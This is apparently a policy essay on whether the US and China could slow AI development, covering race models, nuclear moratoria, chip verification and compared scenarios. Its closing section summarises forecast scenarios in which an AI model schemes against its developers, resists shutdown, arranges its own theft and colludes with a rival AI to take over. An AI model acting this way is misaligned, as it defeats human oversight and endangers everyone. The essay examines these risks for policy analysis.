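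The disagreement about which game the countries are playing is therefore largely a disagreement about risk. Someone who accepts Christiano's estimate of a 50 percent chance of disaster at full speed should probably think that the countries are in a stag hunt. But governments act on their own estimates, and neither Washington nor Beijing talks publicly as though the risk were close to that high.

Both governments also have to be worried. Suppose the United States believes the estimates in the 50 and 60 percent row, while China believes those in the 20 and 40 percent row. China will race whatever the United States does, and the United States, expecting this, is better off racing too. An American government that became convinced of the danger would still have to convince China, and evidence that Chinese scientists could check would probably help more than American speeches. Abraham and colleagues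 also treat a shared assessment of the risks as a condition for cooperation.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue for the stag hunt on different grounds. They argue that rivals in a race compete for something that only one can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other, and that AI is nearly the opposite. A company can refuse to serve customers, as OpenAI does with users in China, though anyone can run DeepSeek's open models, and one country's use of a model doesn't stop another from using it. The stag, in their account, is the benefit of trading profitably and avoiding dangerous misunderstandings.

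This is a good argument for cooperating on AI in general, but a weak reason to expect either country to slow down. Both countries can use the same model, but they can't both have a military advantage over each other. Babic and Wong show that cooperation has benefits, but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. To show that this is a stag hunt, they would need to show that each country would rather join a restrained rival in holding back than race against it.

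### How racers trade safety for speed

Rivals who intend to keep racing can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

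Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n* with *n* teams. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. The figure falls as enmity rises, because winning becomes more attractive, and as rivals are added, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

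Information also changes the result. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated using the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues with *μ* set to 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Development is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead. However, if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking, adding rivals can reduce the danger. When both enmity between teams and the importance of skill are low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

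Domestic rules can reduce the number of competitors, because a government that limits all its companies at once makes them more like a single competitor. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical number of firms, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Two rival governments are at least on the better side of the table's comparison.

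The finding about information, which seems to count against letting rivals inspect each other, depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a weaker country sometimes wins. In its model, countries compete less when they discover they are far apart, and cut corners on safety when they discover they are close. Public information is safer than private information unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. People who expect recursive self-improvement think a small lead in AI could almost guarantee it.

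### Rivals who can respond to each other

Each team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses once and cannot stop, but the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any time and watch each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

In this model, safety research advances at a constant fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any moment once the leading firm moves beyond what safety research can handle, but not before. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* from its own development and shrink at rate *β* from its rival's.

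If both firms keep pace with safety research ("pacing") instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*. In one of the paper's examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so these losses are 0.5 and 1. If the rate at which disaster strikes, suitably averaged, is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. Above 1, pacing is still stable but permanent racing is not. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, so safety work can make restraint easier as well as making AI safer.

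In the middle range, each firm can hold back because it would see the other speed up and could respond. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new models until release, a firm can race in secret and keep the lead it builds, so pacing survives only if the hidden period is short enough. Firms in this model need information about each other to punish cheating, and so to trust a rival that hasn't cheated. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, information was harmful because teams used it to decide how many corners to cut.

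### The problem of being behind

The invented payoffs treat the two countries as equals, but a joint halt would keep China in second place. Suppose the halt is therefore worth 4 to China instead of 7. Holding back then gives China 4 × 0.95 = 3.8, less than the 5 it could expect from racing alone, even at a 50 percent risk. China would race, provided the American halt lasted long enough for it to overtake the United States.

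Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar pattern, which they call Subversion, where the leader pauses while the laggard races. In their model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. One case is a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, in which the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries raced or both paused. By their formulas, the leader in this case prefers to pause, even if the laggard races, when catastrophe is at least 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard joins the pause only when that ratio reaches about 3.6, because it would probably lose if both paused and so has little chance of a safe win to give up by racing.

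If the countries are level, both can hold back once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Being level makes a mutual pause more attractive to the country that would otherwise be behind. But the pause isn't secure, because until catastrophe is almost 9 times as bad as winning is good, each country would still race if it expected the other to.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development, which earned more in each round but risked the loss of everything at the end. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe could expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss, so safety was better for both once the risk passed about 13 percent. Governments have much more at stake than experimental subjects, so this is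 only weak evidence about China.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe are more hopeful in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. *The IAEA Solution* describes another way to get restraint, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides want the exchange to continue, so they don't need an outside enforcer, although such an exchange is very like an agreement.

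Fudenberg and Koh suggest another way for unequal rivals to hold back. In their pacing equilibrium, the follower goes at full speed until it draws level. The leader waits for it, sometimes after racing a little further, and then both advance only as fast as safety research does. The United States would have to let its lead run out, and China would start to hold back only once it caught up, in about a year. The total delay would be the year that the United States can gain alone, plus however long the mutual restraint lasted. American politicians who value the lead for its own sake would hate this plan, but it doesn't require China to accept second place.

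### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

The best historical test of restraint without a treaty began at the end of March 1958, when the Soviet Union said it was halting nuclear tests. This put President Eisenhower under great political pressure, because people around the world were frightened of radioactive fallout (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

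Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to discuss how to detect tests. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October and then stopped. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* reported that the American and British halt was conditional on the Soviet Union setting off no explosions that Western monitors could detect.

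The United States' voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing expired at the end of 1959. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower declared the country free to resume testing and promised only to announce it first. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union still held back for another 20 months, each largely because it expected the others to do the same.

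The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. It carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest explosion in history, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following April. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

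The moratorium had lasted about 34 months, and a delay that long would be very useful in AI. It was possible partly because atmospheric tests were hard to hide, and partly because either side could easily resume testing. American laboratories kept designing weapons throughout, so the United States lost little by waiting. But the ease of resuming also made the moratorium fragile. The Soviet Union could hardly have carried out 31 tests in three months without preparing beforehand, and the moratorium did not prohibit preparation. The rush of tests afterwards also made up for some of the delay, much as an AI race might restart faster if companies had stockpiled chips during a pause.

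Negotiators tried during these years to agree on a permanent ban on nuclear tests, but failed because they disagreed about inspections. The United States wanted eight to ten inspections a year in each country, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three. In June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. On 5 August, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

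The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty avoided the inspection problem by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. It ended atmospheric testing by the two superpowers, but Burr and Montford argue that it helped the arms race continue, because underground testing became routine. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere. A similar AI deal might limit the largest data centres, which are easy to see, and leave companies free to improve their algorithms.

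### Biological weapons in 1969 and nuclear cuts in 1991

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and restricted American work to defensive research, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and its officials doubted that biological ones would be much use militarily, so giving them up made sense whatever the Soviet Union did. The choice resembled the 50 and 90 percent row of the example, though the reason was the weapons' low value as well as their danger.

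In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then greatly expanded a secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

The United States destroyed its biological weapons stocks and turned part of its main research site over to cancer research. Other countries could not easily confirm this restraint, because the same laboratory can study vaccines one year and weapons the next, and some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were still developing weapons in secret. The United States could also have restarted its program, since its scientists kept much of the knowledge they would have needed. The case counts against tacit reciprocity, but it counts at least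 as much against treaties, because the Soviet Union cheated on one that nobody could check.

In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union made reciprocal nuclear cuts without negotiating a treaty. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide, remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and the two countries took thousands of warheads out of service.

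Both governments feared for the security of the Soviet Union's short-range nuclear weapons, which were scattered across republics that might soon be independent. A coup against Gorbachev had failed in August, and the country was falling apart. Each side could see some of the other's restraint, such as bombers standing down, but could not verify that warheads had been destroyed. American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises. The United States put some of its naval weapons into storage and could have redeployed them. Both countries kept thousands of long-range warheads, so neither would have gained much by cheating.

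### Why AI is harder

Monitors can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away, but a training run produces no comparable signal. Companies can use a new AI model for weeks before outsiders hear of it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this hidden period makes pacing harder, and they suggest shortening it with embedded evaluators like those from METR.

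The United States could therefore make its own restraint fairly easy to see. If American companies had to publish audited accounts of how they used their compute, Chinese officials could read them too. American officials would know less about China, because they would see only the models that Chinese companies chose to release. A visible American first move can help reassure China, but the United States would still need some way to see whether China was holding back in return.

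An AI halt is easy to reverse, perhaps easier than a halt in nuclear testing. OpenAI resumed training after 11 days. The United States could announce a six-month halt, as Eisenhower announced a one-year halt on nuclear tests, and extend it only if China slowed down. But it could not undo any progress China made in the meantime. The United States could still retaliate after the Soviet tests of 1961, but if a few months of secret AI progress gave one country a decisive advantage, the other might never be able to respond.

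That possibility weakens the usual reason to expect cooperation between rivals who meet repeatedly. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known end, each player can hold back because the other would punish cheating later. Abraham and colleagues adapt this to a race in which AGI might arrive in any round and end the game. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, countries expect many more rounds, and the threat of retaliation can deter them from cheating. As its arrival becomes more likely, they care less about retaliation and more about being first.

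Tacit restraint should therefore be easiest while AI is still fairly weak and hardest around the time of the Automated Coder, when an extra month would probably do the most good. Growing fear could offset this, since a government that at first put the risk at 20 percent might put it at 50 percent as the danger got closer. But the two governments would have to become frightened at about the same time and notice each other's fear.

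## Whether an agreement could be checked and would last

Unlike tacit restraint, an explicit agreement would let each government inspect the other. But the United States could probably delay AI by about a year without an agreement, so one is worth the trouble only if inspectors would notice serious cheating and the deal would last well beyond a year. These conditions would be hardest to meet for a deal meant to last a decade, like the one in *AI 2040*.

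### Finding the chips

Inspectors would have to confirm that a country's declared data centres were keeping to the rules, and that it had no large undeclared ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI needs so much of it. A frontier data centre, which needs as much electricity as a power station can produce, is also harder to hide than an algorithm that fits on a memory stick.

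Plan A would account for the chips in three steps, according to Astral Codex Ten:

1. The United States and China take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them. The two governments tell them to supply licensed customers only, and send auditors to make sure that they do.
2. They locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and inspectors trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The authors think this would find 98.5 percent of them.
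3. Owners move nearly all the chips to licensed data centres, where the other country's auditors check that the monitoring equipment is working and that nobody has tampered with it.

Chip smuggling could spoil the second step even if both governments were honest. In the July 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo points out that the Chinese government may not know where all the smuggled chips in China are. If it couldn't account for them, American officials would suspect a secret project, and Chinese officials could not prove them wrong. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing the American export controls properly or repealing them.

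The remaining 1.5 percent is close to a worst case. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the team's estimate that if China began a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80 percent interval assumes the American government does its part competently. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which doesn't account for the chance that somebody discovers the project later.

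### What a hidden project could do

To test the plan, the authors imagined a secret Chinese data centre under a hydroelectric power station, and worked out how it would get chips and electricity and how fast its research would go. They concluded that it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 percent chance that such a project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win.

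The result depends mostly on how much a shortage of chips slows research. According to Forethought, the group estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The same rule gives a rough idea of how slow a hidden project would be. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of them do AI research. The table assumes that the leading company has a fifth of those research chips, or 20 million, and shows how many years a hidden project would need to do what that company could do at full speed in 2.5 years, 1.5 years or six months.

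| Full-speed work left when the deal begins | 500,000 hidden chips | 1.5 million | 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 33 | 15 | 9 |
| 1.5 years | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 months | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The top row applies if the Automated Coder is a year away and AI that beats top experts follows 1.5 years later. The median project then needs about 15 years, which fits the authors' claim of more than a decade. But the same project needs about nine years if the deal begins when the Automated Coder arrives, and about three if the deal begins a year after that.

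So the estimate depends heavily on starting early. *Additional research for Plan A* says the outlook is very good if the deal begins a year before the Automated Coder, as it does in the scenario, but that covert projects are much more worrying if it begins deep into the intelligence explosion. The group's forecasts have changed a lot since then. If the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, a deal signed in 2029 would be in the bottom row or too late.

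The table also assumes that the hidden project gets no outside help, but it would learn from everyone else, especially since Plan A makes companies publish their research. Plan A's preference for larger training runs would limit this advantage, because a small project can read about a better algorithm but can't get ten million chips. Plan A would also adjust the speed of the open projects to keep them ahead of any hidden one. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that AI chips may mostly fail after about five years of use, so a hidden project that could not replace them would shrink.

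If a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, Kokotajlo replies, the big companies could get there in a few months, so the case for stopping them is even stronger. That is a good argument that a deal would be urgent, but it doesn't make the deal any easier to check. If research really needs so little compute, an agreement would be both badly needed and nearly unenforceable.

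A low chance of outright victory may not deter every covert project, because a cheater might be content with a modest advantage. One reader argued that China could gain from cheating even if its hidden project never won, because the deal would slow the United States in the meantime. But China would get that benefit by complying too, and its own companies would also slow down.

### Devices, auditors and power limits

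Monitoring devices would reveal the least to inspectors. A device could confirm, for example, that a data centre was only running existing models, without showing them the models or the customers' data. Kokotajlo expects the first round of equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Scott Alexander thinks the technology could be ready in one to two years and has recommended grants to organisations developing it.

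That may be optimistic. Friedman reports that, by the scenario's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet, and work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring had not started or was not on track. He also doubts that any such system could be "trustless", because each country would still have to trust the makers of the devices, whoever judged the evidence, and the other country's original declaration of its chips.

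Sceptics worry most about cheating by a state, which has far more resources than a company trying to dodge an audit. A government controls the building and can put pressure on everyone who works there. It could try to disable the devices or make forbidden work look permitted, and it would have years to practise. Limiting what inspectors can see, in order to protect secrets, makes this cheating harder to catch.

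Choussat and Khoja would avoid this problem by giving up most of the secrecy. They argue in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) that American and Chinese inspectors should work inside the other country's leading AI companies. Inspectors could read, but not change, internal messages, code, work logs and records of how chips were used. They could also visit data centres and question staff. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have similar access to American companies, but these inspectors would represent a rival government.

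Checking could begin almost at once, because the companies already collect most of the information. Many record their employees' screens and keystrokes, and nearly all keep logs of their experiments. Inspectors could use AI to search these records and then look into anything suspicious themselves. With that much access, they could enforce quite detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing research without human direction, or limits on which abilities companies may train.

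The drawback is that each country's inspectors would learn how the other builds its best models. Choussat and Khoja reply that this wouldn't change much, because AI companies leak constantly and determined spies could take their secrets anyway. That describes the present fairly, but a government that had just spent a year improving security at its AI companies would be reluctant to let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, but think an agreement is worth that risk.

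Shared knowledge could also weaken the deal later, because if researchers at an inspected company discovered how to build superintelligence with few chips, both governments would know about it and each could use it in secret. Human inspectors can also make mistakes, and Kokotajlo worries that a company could pass off dangerous training as harmless alignment research, a deception only an expert would recognise. He thinks Plan A's open research would expose this sooner, because companies would publish their logs as they worked.

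A much cruder approach is to limit the electricity available to new data centres. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the investor Albert Wenger proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of data centres each may add. Large data centres are visible from space and give off a great deal of heat, so the two countries could do much of the checking with existing satellites, and nobody would have to examine a model or read a company's messages.

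Wenger would model the rest on nuclear safeguards, under which countries declare their nuclear sites and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks the material and sends inspectors. Governments would declare their large data centres, keep accounts of chips and memory, and admit inspectors at short notice. He says the nuclear system has held for more than fifty years. It did not stop North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

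A power limit would be easy to check, but companies could still improve their algorithms and replace old chips with ones that do more work for the same electricity. At recent rates, more chips and better algorithms each contribute roughly a threefold gain a year. Even a complete freeze on compute would therefore remove only about half of the growth, which would slow progress substantially but not halt it. Algorithms would also improve more slowly if researchers had fewer chips for experiments.

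The three approaches work best together. A power limit and inspectors could start first. As the devices became reliable, they could take over some of the inspectors' work, which would let companies keep more of their secrets. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concludes that workable approaches exist and that research now could reduce later costs and security concerns. He expects much more trouble with detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. A deal about training in large data centres avoids most of that trouble.

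### Who decides that someone has cheated

An agreement needs enforcement as well as a way to detect violations. Under Plan A, each country's own regulator decides first whether a company is breaking the rules. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company that develops a way for AI to keep learning on the job, which might make existing safety methods ineffective. Foreign scientists would notice this in the published logs and raise the alarm. If the Chinese regulator refused to stop the work, the American government would complain, then threaten tariffs or other penalties. It would destroy data centres only if it considered the danger extreme.

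This makes it unlikely that either government would wreck the other's economy over a minor dispute. But a company could do many slightly dangerous things, none of which seemed worth a confrontation. Kokotajlo says he worries most that regulators will approve something that turns out to be very dangerous. Foreign governments could make the same mistake.

A reader of the scenario illustrated this with a story about an Indian company that publishes an incomplete account of a new training method. American officials hear complaints but are also dealing with biased models and data centres that harm fish. By the time they talk to the Indian regulator, companies elsewhere have copied the method. Months later there are signs that the method makes models more deceptive, and the president has to decide whether to threaten a war over a change in a test score. The reader doubted that such a system could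 slow algorithms by more than a factor of two. Governments are much better at controlling chips and factories, which are physical objects.

According to a comment in the same discussion, one of the scenario's authors has since accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation, not from transparency alone. If so, the slowdown depends heavily on the competence of agencies that barely exist. Those agencies would need much less expertise to enforce a fixed limit on chips or power, since an inspector can count chips without deciding whether a training method is dangerous.

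### What would happen after a collapse

Plan A holds back software while compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and ten thousandfold by 2040. Tom Davidson, in his essay for Forethought, calls this compute "dry tinder" and calculates how fast an intelligence explosion would be if the deal collapsed. If each tenfold increase in compute makes an explosion five times as fast, one that began after a collapse in 2033 would be about 25 times as fast as in 2030, and one in 2040 about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040.

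Companies would also have a stock of published algorithms that the Consortium had banned, and a cheater could start using all of them at once. Many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try. Each government would know that a rival could reach superintelligence within days, so it would have a strong reason to go first.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI is without a deal. Someone who thinks the ordinary race is 99 percent likely to kill everyone has little to lose from a faster one. But if the risk were only 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion altogether, Plan A could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

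Davidson would instead start with a ban on new data centres and chip factories while algorithms slowly improve. Kokotajlo calls this "very reasonable" and says he would be happy with such a plan, but he still prefers more chips, partly because a leaked algorithm can't be recalled. He also argues that new designs may break existing safety methods, which a larger version of a familiar model is less likely to do, and that plentiful compute would let companies choose a safer design even if it needed ten times as many chips.

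The choice also affects hidden projects. Better algorithms leak, so the ban on new data centres would help a covert project catch up, and the estimate of more than a decade would no longer hold. Plan A's build-up of compute makes hidden projects less dangerous but a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. Davidson's best argument is that starting with a ban is the easier mistake to correct, because governments can build data centres later if they need them, but will not want to destroy thousands they have already built. That seems right, and it is another reason to start with Wenger's power limit.

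A more drastic alternative would be to destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them. The reader who proposed this expected rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years, which would leave plenty of time to negotiate again if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo replied that it might be as good as Plan A or better, though a hidden project with 100,000 chips would then matter much more, because nobody else would have advanced AI. Destroying the factories would also cause an enormous stock market crash, so it is hard to imagine a government agreeing to it first.

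### Whether anyone would destroy the data centres

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to reduce the risk that either country uses its compute to start an intelligence explosion. Each country would build new data centres where the other could destroy them, such as American ones in Mongolia, and would use chips that stop working unless the other keeps sending them a code. If China saw the United States start an intelligence explosion, it could stop sending the codes and destroy those data centres.

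Davidson sees three problems. China might take days to be sure, and by then the explosion could be over. The United States might have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend its data centres. And China might decide not to act.

He worries most about the last of these, and the comparison with nuclear weapons does not ease that worry. Nuclear deterrence works because each country knows that if it attacked, the other would attack in return. Here each country is supposed to attack in response to a violation, but it knows that its own data centres would be destroyed next. The fear of retaliation that prevents a nuclear attack would therefore also keep China from enforcing the deal.

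Destruction would also leave China weaker. In 2040 it would have a little over half as much compute as the United States, but the United States would have a ten-to-one advantage in the older chips that both countries keep in storage, which would survive. The United States might also have copied its new models to safety. To prevent a quick recovery, China would have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

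Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge, and says it should be, so that nobody presses the button over a trade dispute. He also accepts that a future American president might restart the race and find that nobody dares to respond. He thinks the world would still be better off than today, because other governments would hold back only if they had seen the safety case and thought things would probably be fine. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the judgement of the same regulators whose mistakes he fears most.

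Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically after a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could start a war. It would also be hard to reconcile with Trump and Xi's understanding in Shenzhen that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Friedman adds that exposed data centres could tempt a government to strike first in a crisis, before it lost its own.

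### How long such agreements last

Scott Alexander uses two nuclear precedents to argue that an AI deal would have to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades. Russia suspended New START in 2023 because of tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran "barely made it two years" before the United States withdrew in 2018.

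Better verification would not have saved the Iran nuclear deal or New START. Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying when a new American president withdrew from the deal, and New START broke down over the war in Ukraine, which was unrelated to counting warheads. An AI agreement would face both dangers. A deal signed in 2029 would have to survive American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and a crisis over Taiwan could end it at any time.

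The START treaties are the more encouraging precedent because they show that two hostile powers can admit each other's inspectors for many years, which is why Choussat and Khoja rely on them. But the United States and Russia each had far more warheads than they needed to deter the other. A few hidden warheads therefore made little difference, and neither country could gain a decisive advantage in the weeks after a treaty ended, whereas a short head start in AI might be decisive.

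An AI deal also becomes harder to check as it gets older, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for training. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a training run that took a million chips in 2030 would take about 17 in 2040. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly under a deal, but if training eventually took only a few computers, inspectors couldn't search every university and office for them. Nuclear agreements haven't had this problem, because a warhead needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 1991.

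Friedman reports that the scenario gives its deal about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is a little over 6 percent a year. On average, such a deal would last more than seven of the ten years, far longer than the year or so the United States could gain by itself.

Whether a deal would be safer than an American slowdown without one depends on the risk of an AI takeover if the deal collapsed. Suppose the risk is 10 percent if the deal lasts and 40 percent, the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure, for an American slowdown without a deal. If the deal has a 48 percent chance of failing, it is the better choice only if the risk after a collapse is below about 73 percent. The group's figure for an ordinary race at full speed is 75 percent. Several years of safety research would lower the risk after a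 collapse, but a ten-thousandfold build-up of compute could raise it well above 73 percent. On these numbers, a deal that lets compute accumulate could be worse than no deal, unless governments really would destroy the compute.

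## How the published scenarios compare

An agreement is worth pursuing only if it would turn out better than the alternatives. Several groups have published scenarios for how those alternatives might go, and four sets cover most of the options.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, from April 2025, is a forecast with two endings. A month later, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI described four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, and recommended one of them. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranked five strategies by how much political will they need. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A and also sketches what would happen if the United States chose something else. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, estimated how each of its plans would turn out, and Hamamoto reports the figures. (Anthropic's two versions of 2028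 are left out here because nobody slows down in either.)

In the table, "delay" means extra time compared with a race at full speed. For *AI 2040*, it is Lifland's estimate of the time from the Automated Coder to AI capable of taking over, minus the one year that step would take in a race. Greenblatt's figures are the time available for safety work. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as low, medium or high.

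| Set | Plan | Who slows down | US–China agreement | Delay | Outcome, or risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025, forecast | Race | Nobody | Only one that AIs arrange | None | AI kills everyone |
| | Slowdown | The leading US company | Only after superintelligence | Months | People survive, a few hold power |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, May 2025, recommends the halt | Off Switch and Halt | Everyone | Yes | Perhaps decades | Low |
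| | US National Project | Nobody | No | None | High |
| | Light-Touch | Nobody | No | None | High |
| | Threat of Sabotage | Countries that fear attack | No | Unclear | Medium |
| Greenblatt, October 2025, strategies by political will | A: strong international will | All major powers | Yes | 10 years | 7% |
| | B: strong US government will | United States | No | 1–3 years | Between A and E |
| | C: a willing leading company | That company | No | 2–9 months | Between A and E |
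| | D: a small team inside a company | Almost nobody | No | Little or none | Between A and E |
| | E: almost no will | Nobody | No | None | 75% |
| *AI 2040*, July 2026, recommends A | A: verified slowdown | United States and China | Yes | 5 years | 28% |
| | B: sabotage China | Both, China unwillingly | No | 1–2 years | 50% |
| | C+: domestic regulation | United States | No | 6 months | 55% |
| | C: burn the lead | The leading US company | No | 5 weeks | 60% |
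| | D: race | Nobody | No | None | 75% |
| | S: indefinite halt | Everyone | Yes | Several years or more | No estimate |

The same plan letter can mean different things in different sets of scenarios. In Greenblatt's Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work, while in *AI 2040*'s Plan B it sabotages China.

Lifland's estimate of a five-year delay for Plan A in *AI 2040* is shorter than the decade in the story because it is a median that covers good and bad attempts at the plan. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, described the aim in Axios' *First look* (2026) as spreading development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

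Barnett and Scher compare a worldwide halt with an American race, business as usual and a standoff. They don't include a scenario in which one country regulates its own companies and slows down for a year, so their preference for the halt is poor evidence that a unilateral slowdown would fail.

### One forecast, two endings

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates AI research, and its staff find signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against them. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 because a Chinese competitor is close behind. The two countries' AIs later arrange a peace treaty, but they are cooperating against both governments, and they kill everyone.

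In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and spends some months building models whose reasoning people can follow. China has not agreed to anything at this point. The United States stays ahead by giving OpenBrain the chips of competing American companies. The two governments sign a treaty only after both have superintelligence. China's AI, which is misaligned, secretly makes its own deal with the American AI and later helps bring down the Communist Party.

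The slowdown that saves everyone is unilateral and short, and the treaty comes too late to provide any extra time. The ending isn't very happy either, because a small American committee ends up controlling superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the two endings as human extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". Mowshowitz thinks the slowdown ending is less a strategy than a "hail mary pass", which the scenario allows to succeed to show that success is possible.

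AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) shows more clearly how much the earlier scenario depended on luck. It changes two main assumptions: OpenBrain now has two American competitors only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Expecting trouble, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forms an alliance with China's leading model. In late October 2027, the president orders OpenBrain to switch Agent-4 off. By early November, the United States has fallen behind China for the first time.

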